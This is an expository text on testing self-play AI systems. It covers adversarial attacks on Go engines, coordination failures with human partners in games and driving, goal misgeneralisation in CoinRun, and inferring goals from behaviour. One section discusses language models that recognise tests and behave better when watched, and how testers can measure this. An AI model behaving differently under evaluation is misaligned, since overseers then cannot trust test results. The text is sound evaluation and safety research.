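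The searches that need the fewest resources come first because they may make the rest unnecessary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which trains no opponent. It looks directly for situations in which a system fails and tries to collect a varied set of them, and it does not depend on how the system works inside.

Several adversaries are better than one because training can get stuck. In the nine-round contest, three of the intermediate programs seemed fairly resistant to their own adversaries, but the final adversary beat them all, so the earlier adversaries had probably stalled. Different starting points also lead to different attacks. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings.

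An allowance of 150 GPU-days per adversary is small, but early signs of a weakness can appear with little compute. The run that eventually produced the ring attack first beat KataGo playing without search after 164 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, by the later estimate. The tester needs a reserve for repairs because the ring attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the passing trick.

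The tester should also try the method on a system whose weakness is already known. Timbers and colleagues did this with poker, where the exact best response to some simple players is known. Against a random player in one two-player form of the game, an older poker-specific search found 65% of the possible gain, while their method found 90%. For Go, a fair trial would be to see whether the method can rediscover the ring attack on the 2022 version of KataGo. If it cannot, its failure to find a weakness in a new program is very weak evidence that the program has none.

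### Reporting a search that finds nothing

When a search finds play that defeats a system, the compute it used is an upper limit on what an attack requires. For example, if an adversary wins using 10% of the system's training compute, an attack requires at most that much. A failed search doesn't set a lower limit, because a better method might succeed with less compute.

The original adversary won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on its chance of winning a game. That bound holds only for this adversary against this network at 32 simulations per move. After further training, the adversary won nearly half its games against the same network at a much stronger setting.

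The nine-round program shows that a single search can mislead. The separately trained adversary stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days, when it was winning 4% of its games at 4,096 simulations. A tester with only that result might have called the program nearly secure. The adversary from the ninth round, which took about 7,300 GPU-days in all, won 59% of its games at the same setting.

A report of a failed search should therefore include:

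- the exact version of the system and how much search it used
- what access the tester had
- which methods the tester tried, from how many starting points, and with how much computing
- the best win rate of any adversary, with the number of games and the margin of error
- whether that win rate was still rising when the search stopped
- how the same methods did on a system with a known flaw.

A fair summary might read as follows (the numbers are invented): "Six adversaries, trained with 12% of the system's own compute and unrestricted access to its network, each won at most 3% of 1,000 games against version 4 at 4,096 simulations per move. Two were still improving when we stopped. The same method found the known flaw in version 2 after using 7%." An overseer who reads this can ask for the two adversaries that were still improving to be trained longer, which they wouldn't know to do if the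 summary said only "We found no vulnerabilities."

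## Testing the system with people and in unfamiliar conditions

An overseer has to test a self-play system with people, and in conditions that differ from training, even if a long search for adversaries has found nothing. An adversary in Go is trained to make the system lose, but on the road a self-play system can fail among people who want it to succeed, because they expect it to follow customs it never learned.

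### Two drivers at a junction

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, one from the right and one from the left. Each can go or wait. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the car from the right and the second is the payoff to the car from the left. The numbers are invented.

| | Left car goes | Left car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Right car goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Right car waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

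The drivers do equally well whether the right car or the left car always goes first. Under either rule, neither driver can gain by changing alone. Each rule is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate.

A self-play system drives both cars, so it averages 1.5 per encounter under either convention, and its score can't show which one it has learned. Which one it learns may depend on chance. If untrained cars go half the time, going earns −4 on average and waiting earns 0.5, so both cars learn to wait more often. When the left car goes with probability *p*, the right car earns 2 − 12*p* by going and *p* by waiting, so going is better for the right car once *p* falls below 2/13, or about 15%. The same is true with the cars swapped, so whichever car first becomes cautious enough ends up giving way permanently.

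Suppose the system has learned that the left car goes first, and it meets people who let the right car go first. Both cars go and crash when the system comes from the left, and both wait when it comes from the right. The system averages −5 with these people, compared with 1.5 with copies of itself. More self-play would not help, because 1.5 is the highest average that copies can reach.

An unexpected move by the other player does less harm in a two-player zero-sum game than in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program aims for a shared payoff of 8, but if the human doesn't make the matching choice, both get 1,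 the worst result in the game. Beating human champions at Go is therefore little evidence that a training method will produce a good partner.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both cooks receive the same reward for each delivery. The researchers used five kitchens, including one where the cooks keep bumping into each other and one where neither can finish a soup alone.

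The researchers trained one program by self-play, a second with a changing population of other programs, and a third with a model that imitated a human cook. To build this model, they recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained it on half of the recordings. They trained a second imitation model on the other half and used it as a test partner for all three programs.

The first two programs did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the test partner. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since the partner imitated human play and cooked less well than the programs did. To find out how much, the researchers trained another program directly with the test partner, which gave a rough estimate of the best achievable score. The self-play program scored well below that estimate, so the partner's weaker play could not explain the whole drop.

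The researchers also recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of the programs. The program trained with human data earned significantly more than the other two. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

Watching the games showed what had gone wrong. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only one. It stood waiting for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was busy filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it played as if both cooks would go round in a particular direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

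The program's disadvantage was smaller with real people than with the imitation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play program kept trying to use one delivery route even when someone stood in it, and people learned to keep clear. Testers who judge the program by the team's score then credit it with an adjustment the person made. They should record who gave way and report each person's first games separately from later ones.

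People do not all share one convention either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested programs with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. When the right action depended on the convention, the program trained by plain self-play worked well only half the time. A program trained to cope with several conventions scored higher on average than people did with an expert human partner.

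In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of program in random order and answered questions about the experience. Comparing the programs within each person removes the effect of differences in skill between participants. But people may carry habits from one program to the next, and the random order only spreads this effect across the programs. Carroll's design, with one program per person, is therefore better for measuring a first encounter.

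### Diplomacy and the wrong equilibrium

Conventions also matter in competitive games with more than two players, such as Diplomacy. Seven players fight for control of a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. To capture a well-defended place, a player often needs support from a neighbour, and the support counts only if it exactly matches the attack. Temporary allies therefore have to coordinate, even though the game is zero-sum overall.

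*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained through self-play, without human games, to play the version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk ("no-press"). In a two-player variant, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It took 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck.

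The researchers then tested DORA in the seven-player game by playing one copy of a program against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single copy would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot was one of the strongest earlier programs built from human games. The "human-started" program also learned by self-play, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept using one of them to choose its candidate moves.

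| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

DORA did extremely well when it held six of the seven seats but scored below average when it held only one, which suggests that its strength depends on the other players. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the one people play. The low scores in games between two DORA runs suggest that even the same training method can lead to different equilibria. None of the seven-player tests involved people, so the evidence about human players is indirect.

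An overseer can use cross-play, which tests whether systems from separate training runs can work together, without needing human participants. If two systems trained in the same way from different random starts cannot work together, each one's success with copies of itself depends on conventions that an outsider will probably not share. Even if they can work together, they may share a habit that people find baffling.

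One possible remedy is to start self-play from a policy that imitates people and keep the program close to that policy throughout training, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes. How close it stays varies at random from one action to the next, so the program practises both human-like and more optimised play.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

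In June 2026 a team led by Daphne Cornelisse applied the same idea to driving, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It does not favour waiting one's turn, so a policy can score well while driving in ways that other road users would not expect.

The method has two stages. The researchers first train a small imitation policy, the anchor, to predict what human drivers did in recorded traffic. They then freeze it and train a new policy from scratch by self-play, adding a penalty when the new policy departs from the anchor. If *τ* is the anchor's probability for each action and *π* is the new policy's, the penalty in a given situation is

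λ × Σ τ log(τ/π)

The sum runs over all the actions, and the constant *λ* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.7 in some situation and otherwise keeps going. The sum is 1.03 for a policy that brakes with probability 0.1, but only 0.02 for one that brakes with probability 0.6. The penalty is largest when the policy almost never takes an action that people often take. It applies in every situation the policy reaches in self-play, including those missing from the recordings. Because the reward also shapes the policy, the policy can depart from the anchor where the anchor drives badly.

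The researchers compared policies trained by plain self-play with policies anchored to different amounts of human data. Each policy trained on about 63 years of simulated driving. In the main test, each policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| | Plain self-play | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% |
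| All collisions in replayed human traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| At-fault collisions in replayed traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road in replayed traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Overall score in replayed traffic | 0.967 | 0.968 |

The overall score is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road. It hardly changed, because the anchored policy had fewer collisions but left the road more often. An overseer who looked only at this score would have missed both the two-thirds fall in at-fault collisions and the rise in road departures.

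The anchored policies' collisions were also less violent. In one comparison, 23.3% of the plain policy's 213 at-fault collisions (about 50) changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. Only 2.0% of an anchored policy's 62 at-fault collisions (about one) did so.

The plain policy also finished its scenes faster, in 3.8 seconds on average against 6.4 for the anchored policies, and it went through narrow gaps where they let others pass. It moves fast because the training method values a reward less the later it arrives. This difference in speed makes it unclear why the human data helped. The anchored policies may have learned who is supposed to go first, or they may simply have learned to move more slowly and wait longer. An overseer could find out by testing a plain policy slowed to the anchored policies' average speed.

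A replayed driver can't react, so if the system's car brakes earlier than the recorded human did, the car behind drives into it. The researchers therefore count at-fault collisions separately. Replay can also make an aggressive policy look worse than it would on a road, where other drivers might brake in time. It can't show a standoff like the one at the junction, because the recorded driver keeps moving whatever the system does.

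A good test result can also mislead when developers train the system on the same kind of traffic they use for testing. Policies trained directly against replayed drivers had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, fewer than any self-play policy, but the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. The overseer needs to know which partners the system trained with before giving a good result much weight.

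The anchored policies' at-fault rate also rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in a set of 200 particularly difficult scenes. Some of those collisions were probably unavoidable, because replayed cars cut in without leaving enough room. The researchers say it's an open question how far any of these results carry over to real roads. A tester's next step would be to run the policies in a driving simulator where people control some of the other cars.

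### Moving to another city

A driving system moved to a new city can face different roads, traffic rules and local habits at once. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in only 42% of scenes. They then trained it further by self-play on a map of Singapore, with a penalty for straying too far from the original policy. This raised the success rate to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version they chose.

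Before the extra training, the car left the road in 36.0% of scenes, had a collision in 3.9%, and ran out of time without doing either in another 20.5%. Most of the failures therefore had more to do with unfamiliar roads than with other drivers. In the reverse move, from Singapore to Boston, the car more clearly failed to follow local convention. In one scene, it kept to the left and met another car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

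Self-play in Boston alone brought only modest gains in Singapore, so the researchers concluded that what a policy learns this way is largely specific to the city. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Intuition found the opposite in *TerraZero*. They trained policies using self-play and no human driving data. A policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for one whose training had included Singapore.

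Several things could explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues varied the vehicles, rewards and surrounding traffic between training episodes, which may prevent a policy from relying on the habits of one place. Their simulator also penalises driving against the lane direction, so a policy can learn to follow the lanes on the map and keep left wherever they do. The measures differ too, because realism compares movements with those of human drivers and doesn't count arrivals. Each result in this part of the study is based on only about 100 scenes.

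Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the side of the road, a lane map doesn't show whether drivers in a city usually let others merge. A developer can also train the system a little more once a weakness appears. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their 2025 self-play drivers were only partly robust in unusual scenes, but that a few minutes of extra training made them nearly perfect in those scenes.

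### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also act competently in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which a system does nothing sensible in new conditions.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. The program starts at the left of each level and receives a reward only for the coin, which in training is always at the far right. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps of training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin unless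 it happened to bump into it.

Unlike the reward in the Tartu study, where cars drove round a badly drawn red light, CoinRun's reward matched what its developers wanted, which was for the program to collect the coin. But in every training level, running to the end also collected the coin, so neither training nor more tests on similar levels could have distinguished the goal of collecting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

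A second task in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* involves keys and chests. The program needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the program often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward.

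In CoinRun, a little variety in training was enough to correct the program's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with the coin placed at random in the last 20% of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level. However, the developers had to know to vary the coin's position.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why such failures can persist even when training includes a few levels that reveal them. It considers a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of the training mazes, and a mouse that always runs to the corner earns the full reward of 1 in the ordinary mazes and 0.2 in the others. (These numbers are invented.) Its average reward is 0.992, only 0.008 below the best possible.

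Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may well produce the mouse that runs to the corner. When that mouse is later put in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere 90% of the time, it falls short of the best average by 0.72. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result: if situations that reveal the wrong goal make up no larger a share of training than the shortfall training tolerates, at least one policy that counts as good enough pursues the wrong goal.

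Their proposed remedy is to train on regret, which is the gap between the reward a policy gets in a situation and the reward the best policy would get there. The mouse's average regret is tiny, but its regret is 0.8 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. If training keeps choosing the situations with the highest regret, the mouse will therefore face such mazes until it learns to find the cheese. In theory, a policy whose worst regret is close to the minimum will do well in any mix of situations that the trainer could have chosen.

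In experiments with grid mazes, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but they still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. These methods also need a simulator able to create situations that expose a wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those situations. Such a reward may not be available for driving, because a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

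A tester can use the same idea without retraining by reporting the largest shortfalls alongside the average. A system that does well in 99% of test scenes might fail in the rest because of a random defect, or because it learned a different goal that coincides with the intended one in most scenes. If it fails by driving smoothly and capably to the wrong place, the second explanation is more likely.

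### Changing one thing at a time

These cases suggest four changes to make when testing a system: the partner, the map, the rules, and the link between the reward and its usual signs. In CoinRun, the sign was the end of the level. For a policy meant to drive in a city, a test plan could look like this:

| Change | Keep the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Map, rules, destinations | Replace the copies with a separately trained policy, then with replayed traffic, then with people |
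| Map | Partners, rules, kinds of destination | Use a town that was not in training but has the same traffic code |
| Rules | Partners, map, destinations | Give the side road priority over the main road |
| Usual signs of reward | Partners, map, rules | If destinations in training always lay on main roads, put some in side streets |

A tester who changes several things at once won't know which one caused a failure. The move from Boston to Singapore changed both the roads and the side people drive on, so the tester can't tell from the 42% success rate alone how much each change mattered. To test the change of side separately, the tester could mirror the map of Boston and have everyone drive on the left, keeping the streets otherwise the same.

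Before changing a rule, the tester should check that the system receives it as input. A policy that gets no information about priority signs can't respond to new ones, and the test would only confirm this. If the system receives the rule, the test shows whether the system uses it. In Tartu, hiding the stop lines made almost no difference, so changing them would probably have had little effect too.

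Self-play can also teach a policy to misread other drivers. Suppose cars in training slow down near a junction only when they are about to give way. During training, the policy can then safely treat slowing as permission to go. But a person may slow down to read a street name. Testers can check for this by having a car slow down and then continue without giving way, with everything else unchanged.

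A system that passes each test separately may still fail when two conditions change at once. Four changes that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, and testing one change at a time covers only five, including the original conditions. Testers should add the combinations that will occur in use, such as human drivers in a new town.

When failures depend on a person's habits, 60 people playing five games each should count as 60 trials, not 300. If none of them encounters a failure, the result supports only the claim that fewer than about 5% of similar people would. The tester would learn more by recruiting more people than by asking the same ones to play longer.

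### When the system can tell that it is being tested

All these tests rely on the system behaving the same way in ordinary use. It might not if something in its input showed that it was being tested and its training had given it a reason to act differently.

It is implausible that a board-game engine would play differently because it is being tested. AlphaGo Zero receives the stones on the board, and a position looks the same in a test as in a championship. The network is frozen, and it learned from a reward that depended only on the result of the game, so it had no opportunity to learn that testers exist or that playing differently for them would increase its reward. KataGo plays badly in the strange positions that an adversary creates, but it would make the same mistakes if those positions came up in an ordinary game.

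A driving policy receives more information, and some of it may differ between a simulator and a road. For example, simulated cars might all move with perfect regularity. A policy could come to depend on this and drive differently among people, without in any real sense recognising a test. Changing the other drivers should expose the problem.

Language models need a separate check for whether they behave as well in real use as they do in tests. A test question can differ from a real request in many small ways, such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat. The large amounts of human writing used to train a model may also include descriptions of similar tests. If developers also rewarded good conduct mainly in artificial exercises, the model could learn to behave well in those and less well elsewhere.

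Testers need to measure separately whether a model recognises a test and whether it behaves differently during one, because it might recognise a test and still behave in the same way. To measure recognition, the tester mixes records of tests with records of real use and asks the model to tell them apart. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that can't tell them apart will be right about half the time. The test records should be of the kind used in the actual evaluation, since a school-style quiz is easy to spot.

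To test conduct, the tester gives the model the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 tasks with the signs and 60 of 1,000 without them. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 6.6, so it is unlikely to be chance. The overseer should disregard the 1% rate and recognize that even the 6% rate may be too low, because the model may have noticed signs that the tester forgot to remove.

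## Inferring from behaviour what the system is aiming at

A test shows how a system behaves in the situations that testers thought to try. An overseer who knew what the system was aiming at could also predict how it would behave in others. For example, CoinRun's program would not have surprised anyone who knew it was heading for the end of the level. But the overseer has to work out the aim from the behaviour.

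### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward that the system appears to pursue. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. They assumed that the observer knows how the environment works and that the system acts optimally in it. Under these assumptions, a reward *R* fits the observed policy exactly when, for every alternative action,

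(P − A)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward for each state. *P* holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and *A* holds the corresponding probabilities for the alternative action. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The expression (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state onwards, so the inequality means no alternative action would lead to better states.

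Suppose a robot in one of two rooms can stay or move to the other, and it always goes to room 2 and stays there. The inequality then reduces to R(2) ≥ R(1). Rewards of 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2 satisfy it, but so do 5 and 500, or 0 and 0.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate several causes of this ambiguity. One is that a constant reward fits any policy. If the robot gets the same reward everywhere, going to room 2 is as good as doing anything else, so watching the robot can never rule out this explanation.

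Another cause is the choice of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the system's preferences unchanged, so an overseer can ignore such differences. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Potential shaping is less obvious. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that a developer can choose any function *Φ* of the state, called the potential, and add the following to the reward for each step from state *s* to state *s′* without changing which behaviour is optimal:

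F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0 at the end of the game, the additions sum to −Φ(start) over the whole game, whatever the system does.

In Go, the potential could be the program's current lead in points, with *γ* set to 1. Suppose the lead grows from 0 to 5 and then to 12, and the program wins. The additions are 5, 7 and −12, which sum to 0. A program rewarded for territory in this way therefore has the same optimal play as one rewarded only for winning. An observer who inferred the shaped reward might report that the program's goal includes territory, when its only goal is to win. But developers use shaping to speed up learning, so a program trained with it and one trained without it may play differently if both fall short of optimal play.

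### Winning or winning by the most points

Some goals lead to different play, and an observer can look for positions where the play would differ. For example, a Go program might aim either to win or to get the highest average margin, counting a loss as a negative margin.

| Position | Move A | Move B | To win | To get the most points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even game | Wins 60%, average margin +4 | Wins 50%, average margin 0 | A | A |
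| Comfortable lead | Wins 99%, average margin +1 | Wins 80%, average margin +12 | A | B |
| Game already won | Certain win by 1.5 points | Certain win by 8.5 points | Either | B |
| Game nearly lost | Wins 5%, average margin −30 | Certain loss by 2 points | A | B |

An observer cannot tell from the even game whether the program is trying to maximise its chance of winning or its margin. The same is true of many ordinary positions, because a good move usually improves both. When the program is comfortably ahead or has nearly lost, one move can be enough to tell the goals apart, provided the program judges the position correctly.

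In a game already won, move B fits both goals, while move A counts against the goal of getting the most points. AlphaGo's slack endgame moves count against that goal in the same way. Suppose a program whose only goal is to win plays A half the time, and a program whose goal is to get the most points plays A by mistake 5% of the time. Three A moves in a row are then 1,000 times as likely from the first program. If the second program is so bad at judging endgames that it also plays A half the time, both programs are equally likely to play those three moves, so the moves aren't evidence for either goal.

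The observer may also have failed to consider the right goal. A program that puts winning first, and takes extra points only when doing so doesn't reduce its chance of winning, would choose A, A, B and A in the four positions. Neither of the original goals requires that pattern.

### Winning or beating players like me

An observer cannot tell from games between copies of a system whether it aims to win against any opponent or only against players like itself. Suppose one reward is given for every win and another only for wins over opponents who play the way the system does. In self-play, every opponent is a copy, so the two rewards are identical in every game, no matter how many are played.

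The observer has to bring in a different opponent, and even then a loss is hard to interpret. KataGo's losses to the ring attack could come from a program that does not value beating unfamiliar opponents, but they could equally come from one that tries to win and misjudges rings. A more informative test would offer KataGo easy wins against unfamiliar opponents, in positions it is known to handle, because a program that did not value those wins would have no reason to take them every time.

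### An observer who chooses the environments

Amin and Singh show that an observer who can change the environment can narrow down a system's possible goals much further. In one of their examples, a system in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. The system goes to *y* once *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

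This also shows roughly how much *y* is worth relative to *x*. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the system stays wherever it arrives. Since *x* is seven steps further away, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of *x*. If the system still preferred *x* when *x* was 10 steps away, *y* would be worth at most 0.8⁶, or 26%, of *x*.

With complete control over the environment, the observer can recover the whole reward, apart from its units, in two stages:

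1. The observer lets the system choose between pairs of states, and keeps the preferred state from each pair until only the best is left. The same method finds the worst.
2. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The observer then adjusts the odds until the system is indifferent.

Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best 1, and the state in question 0.3. The system accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, refuses one with 25%, and accepts one with 37.5%. The observer knows from this that the value lies between 0.25 and 0.375, and each further gamble halves that range. Since one environment can test many states at once, about 21 environments are enough to measure the values of 100 states to within 0.01.

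Real observers have less control. In a simulated experiment, Amin and Singh could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. Their method chooses each further maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it can, even if the system responds in the least informative way. Most earlier work had inferred the reward from a single fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

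These results require strong assumptions. The observer must know exactly how each environment works, and the system must act optimally in all of them while pursuing the same reward. The reward must also depend only on the state, which excludes potential shaping, where the added reward depends on the change from one state to the next.

Optimal behaviour is the hardest assumption to defend for a self-play system. When someone changes the environment, a frozen network applies what it learned in training rather than working out a new best policy, so it may play badly. An overseer can therefore use this method only in situations that the system handles well. For a Go program, that means choosing starting positions rather than inventing new rules.

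### Goals and errors of reasoning

An observer who allows for mistakes cannot tell from behaviour alone what the system is aiming at. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for an observer inferring what a person wants, but the argument applies equally to machines. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy.

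For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. All of these explanations fit the play of the same strong Go program:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for a win | Chooses the best move for this reward |
| 1 for a loss | Chooses the worst move for this reward |
| 1 for each move that the program in fact plays | Chooses the move with the highest immediate reward |
| Always 0 | Plays a fixed list of moves, whatever the reward |

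Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy in every situation, so more observations would not help.

People usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. The two researchers measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that this preference does not resolve the ambiguity. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. The explanations in the last two rows are also short, because a program that produces a sensible explanation can be extended to calculate the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into a fixed list or a reward for each move.

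They argue that for people, the sensible explanation is probably the longer one, because it has to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include such differences.

When Yudkowsky wondered whether a quirk in AlphaGo's search caused its close games, he was asking whether its goal or its planner explained them. Similarly, someone who only watched the Tartu cars drive round the red line might have concluded that they were trying to obey the light and doing it badly.

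### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann still think it may be possible to infer goals from behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. An observer could build such "normative assumptions" into the method, for example about which errors are plausible. But people's judgements also vary. In one study the paper cites, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

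The most common assumption is that agents make random errors, choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. This works for occasional slips but not for a mistake the agent makes every time. If KataGo repeatedly fails to save a ring of stones when it could, a method that assumes random errors will eventually infer that KataGo is not aiming to keep such rings.

Their measure of simplicity is also open to question, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. They concede that someone could design a language in which their result is false, but argue that it holds in any reasonable one.

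A program that aims to lose but always chooses the worst move for losing plays exactly like one that aims to win and chooses well. An overseer who only wants to predict the system's moves can often ignore this ambiguity, but it matters when someone corrects the system's supposed mistakes or uses the inferred reward to train another system.

Finally, a machine's developers can tell its overseer the reward, the training method and the search, and nobody has such evidence about a person. This evidence makes it absurd to suggest that AlphaZero was built to lose. It comes from outside the system's behaviour, so it does not contradict the theorem. It also does not settle what the network learned, since the agent in CoinRun learned a different goal even though its reward was correctly specified.

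### Predicting a decision in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume instead that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise but not the system's model of how the world works. They ask whether its past behaviour then determines what it will do in a new environment.

They assume that the system is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the outcomes of every available decision in the training environment. They call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every model of the world that fits the data, some alternative is better. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

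Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to cure as many patients as possible. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels. The table shows the share of all patients in each group when everyone receives the same treatment.

| Blood pressure and outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, recovers | 0.2 | 0.4 |
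| Level 1, does not recover | 0.2 | 0 |
| Level 0, recovers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Level 0, does not recover | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Treatment B cures 60% of patients and treatment A cures 40%, so the system chooses B. Now suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

The 40% who were already at level 1 are unaffected. B cures all of them and A cures half. The other 60% have never been at level 1 in the data, so the system could believe anything about how they would respond there.

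The worst case for B is that the system believes B would cure none of this 60% and A would cure all of them. Its expected cure rate is then 0.4 for B and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for A, so B minus A is −0.4. In the worst case for A, the beliefs are reversed. The expected cure rate is then 0.2 for A and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for B, so A minus B is −0.8.

The general formula gives the same bounds. The smallest possible advantage of B over A is the share of patients at level 1 who recover on B, plus the share at level 1 who don't recover on A, minus 1:

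0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

For the advantage of A over B, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's smallest possible advantage over it is above zero. For A and B, both of these bounds are negative, so the observer can rule out neither, and the system is not even weakly predictable. It always chose B in training, but it might believe that A is better once everyone takes the second drug.

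### When the bounds are useful

The prediction improves when the new situation was already common in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of patients were at level 1, that B cured 80% of all patients within that group, and that A failed to cure 60% of all patients there. B's advantage is then at least 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. The observer can therefore rule out A, and since there are only two treatments, the system is strongly predictable.

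For a self-play driver, by contrast, behaviour in training often rules out almost nothing. Suppose other cars refused to give way in only 2% of its training encounters, and the overseer wants to predict its choice between two manoeuvres on a road where every car refuses. Neither share in the formula can exceed 0.02, so the bound is −0.96 at best.

Extra assumptions can tighten the bounds. If the patients at level 1 differed from the others only in their blood pressure, B would cure everyone taking the second drug and A would cure half of them. A system with this information would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that even a partial version of this assumption tightens the bounds.

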